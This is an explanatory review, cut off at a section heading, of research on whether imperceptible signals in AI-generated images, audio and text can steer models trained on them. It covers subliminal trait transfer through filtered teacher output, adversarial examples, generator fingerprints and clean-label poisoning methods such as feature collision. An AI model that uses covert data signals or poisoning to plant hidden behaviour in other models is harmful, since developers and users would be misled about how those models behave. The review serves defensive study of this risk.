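# Imperceptible signals in AI-generated media and their effect on models trained on it

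## The question, and what counts as an imperceptible signal

Some of the pictures, sound and text that generative AI models produce ends up, on purpose or by accident, in the data developers use to train later models. Researchers want to know whether this output can carry patterns that people do not perceive and that change how the later models behave. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made an image model favour bananas, then filtered its fruit pictures until no bananas remained. About half of the remaining pictures were of apples. A second model trained on those pictures drew a banana for 25.6% of prompts asking for its favourite fruit, compared with 2.1% for a model trained on pictures from an ordinary generator.

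A person checking the second model's training set by eye would have seen fruit in market stalls and on picnic blankets, and found nothing to worry about. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar transfer in text, for unwanted behaviour as well as for favourite animals. It concludes that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

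### From one model's output to another's training data

Developers usually build a large model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, on an enormous collection scraped from the web, consisting of text for a language model or captioned pictures for an image generator. Nobody looks through such a collection. Software removes duplicates, broken files and some unwanted material, and the rest is used for training, including AI-generated items. The result is called the base model. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, to give the model a style, a skill or a way of behaving. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their second model on 164 pictures, whereas the largest public collections for pretraining image generators list billions.

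Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. A layer of a network stores its weights as a matrix W, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is multiplied by a constant and added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Using LoRA may also affect the results of the experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the best-known transfer effect in text depends on it.

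Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models or to pass an ability from one model to another, and they often filter the teacher's answers before training the student on them. Researchers use the same procedure to test for hidden signals. They give a copy of a base model some trait, such as naming owls as its favourite animal, and collect its output on unrelated tasks. They then delete whatever refers to the trait and train a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. The remaining examples, called carrier data, do not express the trait but may still transmit it.

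Image generators seldom learn from pixels directly. A latent diffusion model first compresses each picture with a separate network called an encoder. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the encoder turns a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) into a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers at each (16,384 in all). During training, the program adds random noise to this grid and the main network learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, and then a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. In an autoregressive image model, the encoder typically replaces each small region with a code from a fixed list, and the main network learns to predict the codes one after another, like words in a sentence. OpenAI's first DALL-E, from 2021, represented a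 picture as 1,024 codes drawn from a list of 8,192.

In both designs, the encoder compresses each picture before it reaches the part of the model that learns to generate images. A faint pattern can affect the generator's weights, however little of it a person sees, but only if it survives this compression. Wang and colleagues froze the encoders and applied LoRA only to the denoising network, so anything their student model learned from the pictures came from the compressed versions.

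### Four premises

The argument that generated media can change later models in ways nobody sees depends on all four of its premises.

1. Generated media carry hidden signals, that is, patterns that people do not perceive, or cannot connect with their effect, but that training can pick up.
2. Training on such media does pick them up.
3. What training picks up steers the new model in a particular direction and does not merely mark it.
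4. The effect survives in a real training set, where any one generator supplies a small share of the items and many of them have gone through resizing, compression and filtering.

Evidence for one premise is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, show that networks respond to patterns people overlook, but the network has already finished training and learns nothing from them. A watermark that reappears in a new model's output proves only that the model picked up the mark. The banana experiment bears on the first three premises together but leaves the last one open, because every picture in the student's fine-tuning set came from the biased teacher.

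### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Engineers usually call a change imperceptible if it stays below a measured bound. For pictures, the usual bound limits the largest pixel change. If x is the original picture and x′ is the altered version, with every red, green and blue value on a scale from 0 to 255, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε must hold for every value i, where ε is the bound. This rule is popular largely because a computer can enforce it while searching for an effective alteration, but it is a poor guide to what people see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a whole picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but, for most pictures, a large one by any measure of this kind.

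Perceptual distances are designed to match human judgments of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel distances do. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the most widely used one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS runs both pictures through a network trained for another visual task, usually recognising objects, and compares the network's internal activations at several depths. The distance is a weighted sum of the squared differences, averaged over positions in the picture. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and used part of them to set the weights. Blurring a picture produces a large LPIPS distance, consistent with how different it looks to people, even though the pixel-by-pixel distance is small.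 But LPIPS inherits some oddities of the networks it uses. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) moved distorted pictures sideways by one pixel, which reversed the LPIPS ranking of which of two was closer to the original in about 3% of cases. They also showed one example to viewers, none of whom changed their judgment.

The bound for audio has a firmer basis because hearing researchers have long studied what the ear misses. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect known as masking, so an added sound need not be quiet in absolute terms if the recording masks it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, split recordings into short overlapping windows and computed, for each window and frequency, the level below which an added sound should go unheard.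 They then searched for alterations that stayed below those levels and made a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence of their choosing, and they succeeded on all 1,000 recordings.

A bound is a prediction about what people can perceive. The other way to define "imperceptible" is to test people directly and call a change imperceptible if they cannot detect it. The classic test is forced choice, in which participants must pick one of two options. Guessing scores 50%, so a score reliably above that shows that participants can detect some difference. Qin and colleagues ran three listening tests on the same kind of audio. When asked whether a single clip contained any noise, listeners said yes for 23% of the altered clips and 19% of the clean ones, a difference within the range of chance. When given both versions and asked which sounded more natural, they picked the clean one 66% of the time.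 When asked whether two clips were identical, they said yes for 76% of the pairs with one altered clip and 85% of the pairs that were identical. Listeners could therefore faintly hear the alteration when they had two clips to compare, but not when they heard only one.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether each of a series of bird photographs had been altered by an attack. The participants had first seen examples and knew what to look for. They did badly when the largest pixel change was one or two levels out of 255, but they were right more often than not at four levels and over 80% of the time at eight. Eight levels is the usual limit in research on attacks and defences, so much of what that research calls imperceptible is visible to ordinary people who have been warned.

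Gilmer and colleagues note that such results also depend on how much time the observer has and whether they want to find a difference. Someone who screens training data has little time and no original to compare with. If a model generated a picture from scratch, no original exists. A looser standard from the same paper, the non-suspicious input, fits this situation. It includes anything that would look to a person like a real item.

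"Imperceptible" can also describe content that is visible but unrelated in meaning to its effect, a case that neither a bound nor a detection test captures. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses "covert influence" for a bias that a student model acquires from data in which human readers or other language models find little or no trace of it. Cloud and colleagues count text as related to a trait if it mentions the trait directly or is associated with it, as "the country where Paris is located" is with France. This third meaning is the broadest and the hardest to verify. A pixel bound can be computed, but a claim that two things are unrelated in meaning always rests on someone having looked for a connection and not found one.

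### A crop, a list of numbers and an apple

Trimming 2% off a picture and stretching it back to its original size is a large alteration when measured by the largest pixel change, because a value can jump by most of the 255 levels wherever a dark outline moves onto a light background. Whether people notice depends on the set-up. Ghildyal and Liu tested shifts rather than crops of this kind. They showed 30 viewers pairs of 256-pixel pictures side by side, after telling them that one might have moved. The viewers called the two the same in 80.7% of responses when the shift was one pixel, 56.0% at two pixels and 26.7% at five, which is about 2% of the width. For identical pairs the figure was 93.3%. Trimming 1% from each side of such a picture and rescaling it moves points near the border by about two and a half pixels and the centre hardly at all, so it should be harder to spot than the five-pixel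 shift. In the pilot study, people who were not warned tended to miss the differences altogether.

Networks can be more sensitive than people to small shifts. Ghildyal and Liu cite an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which an image classifier changed its top prediction for 30% of 1,000 pictures after a shift of one pixel. A crop is still not a hidden signal, because it need not correlate with any behaviour. The pixel bound also does not match what people notice, since they miss a crop that exceeds it and see an eight-level attack that stays within it.

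Only the definition by meaning covers subliminal learning. For example, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384, and a student trained on thousands of these lists will name the owl as its favourite animal. An instrument cannot measure how a list has been altered, because there is no original to compare it with. A reader can see every digit but cannot tell that the model was instructed to love owls or that the lists will affect the student. One could test for detection by asking which of two lists came from the owl-loving model, but in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Alex Cloud says that even the model that produced the numbers cannot sort them better than chance.

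In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that inadequate filtering left meaningful references to the trait in the data. Numbers do have associations, and Cloud and colleagues removed 666 and 911 from some of their sets for that reason. Their best reply is that the trait mostly fails to transfer when teacher and student come from different base models, whereas a leftover reference to owls should transfer it to any model that can interpret the reference.

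An ordinary apple picture from a generator biased toward bananas is the hardest of these cases to classify. It too has no original and hides nothing from view. But apples and bananas are related in meaning, since either would satisfy a request for a fruit, and Wang and colleagues call their carrier data semantically opposing, where others call theirs neutral. A picture also contains much besides its subject. If the biased generator drew its apples a little yellower, or lit and arranged them as it did bananas, a person comparing its pictures with those of an ordinary generator might see the difference and understand it. A filter that checked only which fruit was the main object would have let such pictures through. The signal would then be one that people had overlooked, which is a weaker finding than a signal they cannot see. The definition by meaning is harder to apply to images than to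 numbers, so a claim of hidden transfer through images needs a comparison of the pictures as well as a filter.

### Small changes that sway people too

All three definitions assume that what people don't notice doesn't affect them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They altered photographs to push a group of neural networks towards a wrong answer, then checked whether the alterations pushed people's choices in the same direction.

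In a first experiment, 38 people saw each picture for an instant and had to say, for example, whether it showed a cat or a dog. They made more mistakes when the alteration pushed networks towards the wrong animal than when the researchers flipped the same alteration upside down, which keeps its size and most of its statistics but spoils its effect on networks. However, the changes were large, up to 32 levels, and may have covered up useful detail. The later experiments removed that problem. In the most telling one, 389 people looked for as long as they liked at two versions of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck", while the photograph itself showed neither. In some blocks of trials they had to pick the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. They tended to pick the version altered towards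 whichever one they were asked about, as the networks predicted. Dislike of the more distorted version can't explain this, because it would have led to the same answer to both questions.

When no pixel changed by more than two levels, under 1% of the scale, people chose in line with the alteration on 52% of trials. A neural network that had played no part in making the alterations did so on 85.3%. People were only two points above chance, but the effect was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, an earlier and more sceptical study, found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of pictures and answers. The two results differ less than they seem to, because 52% is also near chance, and detecting such a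 small effect takes hundreds of participants.

Veerabadran and colleagues measured how alterations influenced people's choices but did not ask whether anyone saw them. Redgrave and Czajka measured detection, and their participants did poorly at two levels. Together the studies suggest that a change too small for most people to report can still influence what they choose, although the studies used different pictures, attacks and participants, and nobody has shown both effects in the same sitting. Larger alterations become visible. *L-WISE* (2024) uses alterations of this kind to help people learn to tell categories apart, and in one of its enhanced pictures, what looks like an extra antelope appears in the foreground.

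A signal is imperceptible if people do not notice the pattern or cannot link it to its effect, even when it influences them. Some of these patterns are not specific to one network. Veerabadran and colleagues tried two quite different network designs and found that alterations from both swayed people. They attribute the overlap to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks respond to. Signals of this type should transfer between models more readily than the number sequences that carry a preference for owls.

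### Marking, steering and degrading

A model's uptake of a signal is, on its own, little evidence of harm. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator adds so that a detector can recognise its output, and it may reappear in a model trained on that output. This is called marking, because the watermark identifies where the training data came from but leaves the model's preferences unchanged. Steering changes the model's behaviour in a particular direction, such as towards bananas, owls or bad safety advice. Visible data routinely steers models, and a training set full of banana pictures would produce a model that draws bananas. The claim at issue therefore requires a signal that is imperceptible and also steers the model.

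Steering also differs from model collapse, in which successive generations of models trained on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy, with rare things disappearing first and common ones taking over. The banana experiment distinguishes the two because the untouched base model mostly drew apples. Collapse would have produced more apples, as would imitation of the training pictures, but the student drew fewer. A comparison student, trained on the same number of pictures from an ordinary generator, drew apples about as often as the base model. Decline and steering can also occur together. The students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments lost about four points on a standard test of knowledge and language understanding while they acquired their teachers' preferences for particular animals. A drop in quality is therefore not evidence for or against steering, and the informative experiments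 are those with a control student.

Signals also differ in whether someone designed them. Watermarks, poisoned training pictures and the audio of Qin and colleagues are deliberate. Their designers could measure how well the pattern worked and keep improving it, and Qin and colleagues had complete access to the recogniser they were attacking. Other signals are incidental. Wang and colleagues chose the preference for bananas, but they did not choose the unknown pattern through which pictures of other fruit passed it on. Results with deliberate signals show what is possible and probably overstate the effects of incidental ones.

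However, the designer of a signal must balance its strength against how hard it is to notice. When Qin and colleagues reworked their audio to withstand the echoes of a simulated room, listeners reported noise in 83% of their judgments, against 6% for clean recordings. An incidental signal avoids this trade-off because nobody knows what to look or listen for, but nobody has strengthened it to survive resizing, compression or dilution among billions of other items.

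## Patterns that models use and people cannot see

Generated media can carry hidden signals only if pictures can contain patterns that a network uses and people overlook. The earliest clear evidence of such patterns came from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and used a program to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, with changes that were hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled a varied set of photographs "ostrich" after such changes. The researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

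Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The changes also worked on networks they were not designed for. Digits altered to fool one small network made a second one misclassify 20.3% of them, while larger random noise caused it no errors. Some altered digits even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. A quirk of a single training run could not explain this, so Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the weakness was related to the data.

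### Many small pushes in one direction

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation for why such small changes matter. It starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the picture and w the list of weights, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A high score might mean "cat" and a low one "dog". Adding a small change η to the picture shifts the score by w·η.

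A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each input moves by 2/255, or two brightness levels. If every move has the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If the signs are random, most of the products cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.03, because the size of the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs (about 388).

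The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities converts a score of −5 to a "cat" probability of under 1%. Adding 11.8 to the score raises that probability above 99%, while adding 0.03 barely changes it. The image changes that produce these two shifts are the same size at every pixel, so a viewer has no more reason to notice one than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones. The classifier responds to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the picture are far stronger.

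Many components of deep networks behave almost linearly, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore created adversarial examples by calculating whether raising each input value would increase or reduce a network's error, then changing every value by the same small amount in the direction that increased it. One such step changed how GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, labeled a photograph, even though no value changed by more than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. They also tried to protect a digit classifier by training it on digits with random noise added, but it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits. Training on adversarial examples cut the error to 17.9%.

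The linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. Under the linear account, that response should have been close to linear, but it bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain why each weight is positive or negative. A weight may be positive because a faint pattern really does correlate with cats, or because of an accident in training. This matters for hidden signals because another model can learn something useful only from a pattern that is really there.

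### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number that can be computed from a picture, such as how furry its subject is, scaled so that its average is zero. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over pictures x is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if an attacker can make the average of y·f(x + δ) negative by adding a small change δ to each picture. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether it measures a cat's ears or a texture too faint for anyone to see.

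Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and a subset of the larger ImageNet collection sorted into nine groups of animals. They first trained a classifier in the normal way. For each training picture, they then picked another category and altered the picture slightly until the classifier put it in that category. They labelled the altered picture with the new category, trained a fresh classifier on only these relabelled pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

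In one version, they picked the new category at random, which made the visible content nearly useless as a guide to the label. In the other, they always moved a category to the next one on the list. Every dog became a "frog", and every picture labelled "dog" showed a deer. A classifier that learned what a person would learn from this set would call dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The fresh classifiers did much better than that on the ordinary photographs:

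| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random category and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next category and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original categories in that subset are dogs.

The 43.7% accuracy matters because the classifier had never seen a dog labelled "dog". It had learned to recognise dogs only from small alterations to pictures of deer. It could still recognise dogs in unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain similar patterns. These patterns help to tell categories apart, but people cannot see them.

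The claim that people cannot see the changes rests on how small they are. The limit for CIFAR-10 is about 2.3 levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly over the picture, though single pixels could change more. Ilyas and colleagues describe the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals but did not test this with viewers. Their description is plausible, because Redgrave and Czajka's participants did badly at spotting changes of up to two levels, though in larger pictures.

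In an experiment that worked in the opposite direction, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a classifier hardened against attack. A new classifier, trained on these pictures without any hardening, classified 85.4% of normal test pictures correctly. Under a weak attack it classified 48.2% correctly, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained on the originals. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the pictures, not the training method.

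This also explains the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had noticed. Two networks that learn from similar photographs tend to find similar faint patterns, so reversing one of those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered using a sixth network, a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

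### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019, *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published a set of replies with answers from the original team. One reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested whether the alterations were as free of visible content as they seemed. Goh trained a very simple classifier that could use only robust features, ones that a small change cannot reverse. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, so the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary visual cues, which account for some of the 63.3%. On the set with the fixed shift it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

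In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained networks on unaltered pictures with wrong labels. A partly trained classifier labelled all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test. In another experiment, a network that could read handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained on the labelled clothes read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace attributes these results to distillation, in which even the first network's wrong answers reveal enough about how it sorts pictures for a new network to learn much of the same skill.

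Nobody looking at a dress labelled "8" would guess that it teaches a model to recognise digits, though the picture and label are both in plain view and the information is in their pairing. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the comparison with distillation but think it supports their view. A teacher that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and the student will learn the association, which is often correct. The researchers add that their experiment works when teacher and student have different designs, so the student must be learning features, not just copying weights.

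The sharpest challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one classifier while ten others trained on the same task still gave the right answer. Each step of the search pushed the target towards the wrong answer and the other ten towards the correct one. The perturbations changed no pixel by more than eight levels, and they fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard perturbations fooled new networks 52.1% of the time.

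Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The new classifier gave the correct label for 2.5% of ordinary test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible animals and learned nothing from the perturbations. Even with standard perturbations, the classifier in this replication relied more on visible content, choosing the shifted label for 40.4% of test pictures and the correct one for 23.7%. With a different way of limiting the change, it chose the correct label more often than the shifted one, 33.2% to 27.3%. How far a classifier relies on hidden patterns when visible ones contradict them evidently depends on details of the set-up.

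Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which models learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer between networks, as their theory predicts. That seems right, and it means in practice that an invisible change is more likely to contain a pattern a new model could learn if it misleads networks trained separately. A change that misleads only one network may reflect a peculiarity of that network.

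### Fingerprints that nobody added

The patterns in these experiments either occurred naturally in photographs or were strengthened by someone trying to fool a classifier. Image generators also leave patterns of their own that nobody intended. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for them in pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the main image generators before diffusion models. They used a method from camera forensics that identifies a camera by the faint, fixed pattern that flaws in its sensor leave on every photograph.

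Marra and colleagues smoothed each picture with a filter and subtracted the result from the original to remove the scene. The residual that remains consists of a fingerprint, which is shared by every picture from the same generator, and noise that varies from picture to picture. Averaging many residuals reduces the noise and leaves the fingerprint. With 512 pictures, a regular grid-like pattern appeared, although they had to amplify it to make it visible in print. They then matched new pictures to the nearest fingerprint, choosing among 20 sets of generated pictures and two cameras, and were right 90.3% of the time, or 90.1% after light JPEG compression. The same year, *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) used a trained network and also reported stable fingerprints specific to each model.

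GANs have mostly gone out of use, but the image generators that replaced them also leave fingerprints. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small network on square patches 64 pixels wide and combined its predictions across each picture. It identified the right source among 25 recent generators 98.9% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. All 25 had received the same prompts, so the network could not rely on differences in subject matter. Among 27 generators whose pictures were collected in the wild, including some closed commercial systems, it was right 95.0% of the time. The network was trained on only 750 pictures from each generator.

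Such patches are too small to show much of a scene, and Livne and colleagues conclude from further tests that the network relies on a local, low-level signal. When they also trained it on degraded pictures, it kept working after JPEG compression, resizing and cropping, though heavy blur impaired it most. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) finds traces of the generator in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where a change alters brightness by only a few levels. Blurring distorts those bits, but even in blurred pictures they preserved more information about the generator than the full colour values of undamaged pictures did.

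The first premise therefore holds for current generators in at least one sense, because their pictures contain consistent patterns that a network can detect and that people do not appear to see. However, Livne and colleagues did not test human viewers, and they trained their network with labels naming each picture's source, which pushed it to find patterns that identify the source. A model trained on the same pictures for another purpose might not learn them.

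### Search models that prefer generated pictures

In image search, models respond to something in generated pictures even though their task is not to identify such pictures. A typical system encodes the query text and each picture as lists of numbers, then ranks the pictures by how well their lists match the query's. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave such systems a collection of real photographs and a generated counterpart for each. To make each counterpart, they merged the photograph's five human captions into one description, used Stable Diffusion to generate several pictures from it, and kept the one closest to the original.

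The captions also served as search queries, so the generated pictures might have followed the wording more literally. Xu and colleagues checked this by asking five people which picture in each pair suited the query better. For one of their two collections, people preferred the real photograph in 46.25% of cases and the generated picture in 13.75%, and saw no difference in the rest. The search models tended to prefer the generated pictures, but to different degrees. FLAVA ranked the matching generated picture first for 61.3% of queries and the matching photograph first for 8.9%. For ALIGN, the figures were 41.6% and 35.8%, while BEIT-3 ranked each kind first almost exactly equally often.

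Xu and colleagues trained the same search model from scratch several times, each time replacing a larger share of its photographs with generated counterparts while keeping the total constant. The larger the share, the more strongly the model favoured generated pictures and the worse it became at finding real ones. They warn of a cycle in which search engines promote generated pictures, making them more likely to end up in the next training set. They observed the effect of training data on the model's preference but did not run the full cycle.

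To look for the cause of the bias, Xu and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty for scoring a generated picture above its real counterpart. A moderate penalty almost removed the bias, and stronger ones reversed it. The retraining had shifted the encodings of very different generated pictures in much the same direction. When the researchers applied the opposite shift to photographs, the original model ranked them above the generated pictures. They infer that generators add some shared, invisible information, perhaps resembling a watermark. The similar direction of the shifts is better evidence that generated pictures have something in common than the change in ranking is, because the penalty had selected a shift that lowers scores, and the opposite shift could be expected to raise them.

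Studies of other media have found the same preference. *Generative Ghost* (2025) reports that video search models tend to rank generated clips above real ones, whichever generator made them. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested text search models at successive stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the models had no consistent preference. Contriever, for example, scored 27.7 at placing relevant human passages first and 22.7 for versions rewritten by a language model. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries and web passages from 2016, it scored 24.0 for the human passages and 31.0 for the rewritten ones.

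A search model trained on MS MARCO can come to favour generated text without having trained on any, because the dataset predates modern chatbots. Fine-tuning on generated text also produced a pronounced preference for it. When Xion and Nejdl measured the predictability of text with the search models' own encoders, it matched relevance hardly better than chance. This counts against the popular explanation that language models write more predictable sentences and search models rank predictable text higher, and it remains unknown what the models respond to.

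### The missing step to steering

None of this shows that an accidental pattern can make a later model prefer bananas. A fingerprint that appears equally on all of a generator's pictures contains no information about fruit, so a new model trained on them could at most learn to reproduce the fingerprint. To pass on a preference, the pattern would have to differ between the generator with the preference and the same generator without it.

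Livne and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can exist. Their 25 generators included fine-tuned and distilled relatives, about ten of which used the same component to turn compressed encodings into pixels, and the network could still separate them. But it often confidently assigned the outputs of fine-tuned versions it had not trained on to a relative it had trained on. Fine-tuning seems to preserve most of the fingerprint that related models share and add a smaller trace. An attribution test cannot show whether that trace reveals the behaviour that fine-tuning instilled, or whether a student would learn the behaviour from it.

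The search results come closer, because there the generated pictures changed what a model favoured, but the model favoured generated pictures whatever they showed. Generator traces can also simply make a model less accurate. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) added increasing amounts of generator artefacts to real training photographs. Any amount made the resulting classifier worse at telling aircraft models apart, while accuracy on ImageNet's broad categories fell only with fairly large amounts.

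Findings about classifiers may also not apply to how image generators learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features, which work well for classifiers, are much less useful in other kinds of training, including that of diffusion models. A classifier only has to separate categories, so it can use any pattern that predicts the label. A faint pattern of that kind may contribute little when a model has to reproduce whole pictures.

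Someone who designs the pattern could use the relabelling experiment's method to steer a model. Nakkiran noted that an attacker could alter the pictures in the same way but keep their correct labels. By the symmetry of the set-up, a classifier trained on them should give the shifted label to 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Anyone checking the training set would find the pictures correctly labelled. The attacker would need to alter every picture in it, though later work on clean-label poisoning has greatly reduced this requirement.

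## Poisoning with changes too small to notice

An attacker who posts pictures online for a scraper to collect controls only a tiny share of the training set and often cannot choose the labels. Clean-label poisoning works within these limits. The attacker alters a few training examples so slightly that a person would still give them the same labels, and a model trained on them then makes a mistake the attacker chose. Unlike an adversarial example, the input that triggers the mistake is unaltered.

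### A search inside a search

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the poisoner's task as two nested problems. Suppose a training set contains N pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and the poisoner may add a small change Δᵢ to some of them. F(x, θ) is the network's output for picture x when its weights are θ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The developer, who knows nothing of the changes, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

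θ(Δ) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

The poisoner looks for changes that make the finished network give a chosen wrong label y* to a chosen target picture t:

choose Δ to minimise L(F(t, θ(Δ)), y*), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

θ(Δ) makes this problem hard to solve. To know exactly how adjusting Δ slightly would affect the result, the poisoner would have to trace the adjustment's influence through every step of training, which takes far too much compute for a deep network. In practice, poisoners therefore solve an easier problem and hope that the solution also works for the original one.

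### Making two pictures look alike to the network

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a method called feature collision. A classifier's last layer sorts pictures by their features, which are the activations of the layer before it. The poisoner takes a photograph of a dog and searches for a version that still looks like the dog but has almost the same features as the target, such as a photograph of a particular fish. People label the altered photograph "dog". When the last layer is trained on it, the boundary between the two categories has to move to put the altered photograph on the dog side. Because the target has almost the same features, it usually ends up on the dog side too.

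Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network whose earlier layers were frozen, so that only the last layer learned to separate dogs from fish. They added one altered picture to 1,800 normal ones, and repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test photographs as the target. The attack succeeded every time, while accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. It also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to two levels out of 255, which Redgrave and Czajka's participants did badly at spotting. However, the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture, however odd. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

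When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, a single altered picture failed. The network adjusted its early layers until the picture's features moved back among those of its own category, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different pictures before altering them. On CIFAR-10, where 50 pictures are 0.1% of the training set, this made the network classify a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The copy had an opacity of 30%, which can shift a pixel value by as much as 76 levels. Shafahi and colleagues say the copy is often hard to recognise in such tiny pictures, but they did not test viewers, so this experiment is weaker evidence for a hidden signal than the one with two-level pixel changes.

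### Matching the direction of training

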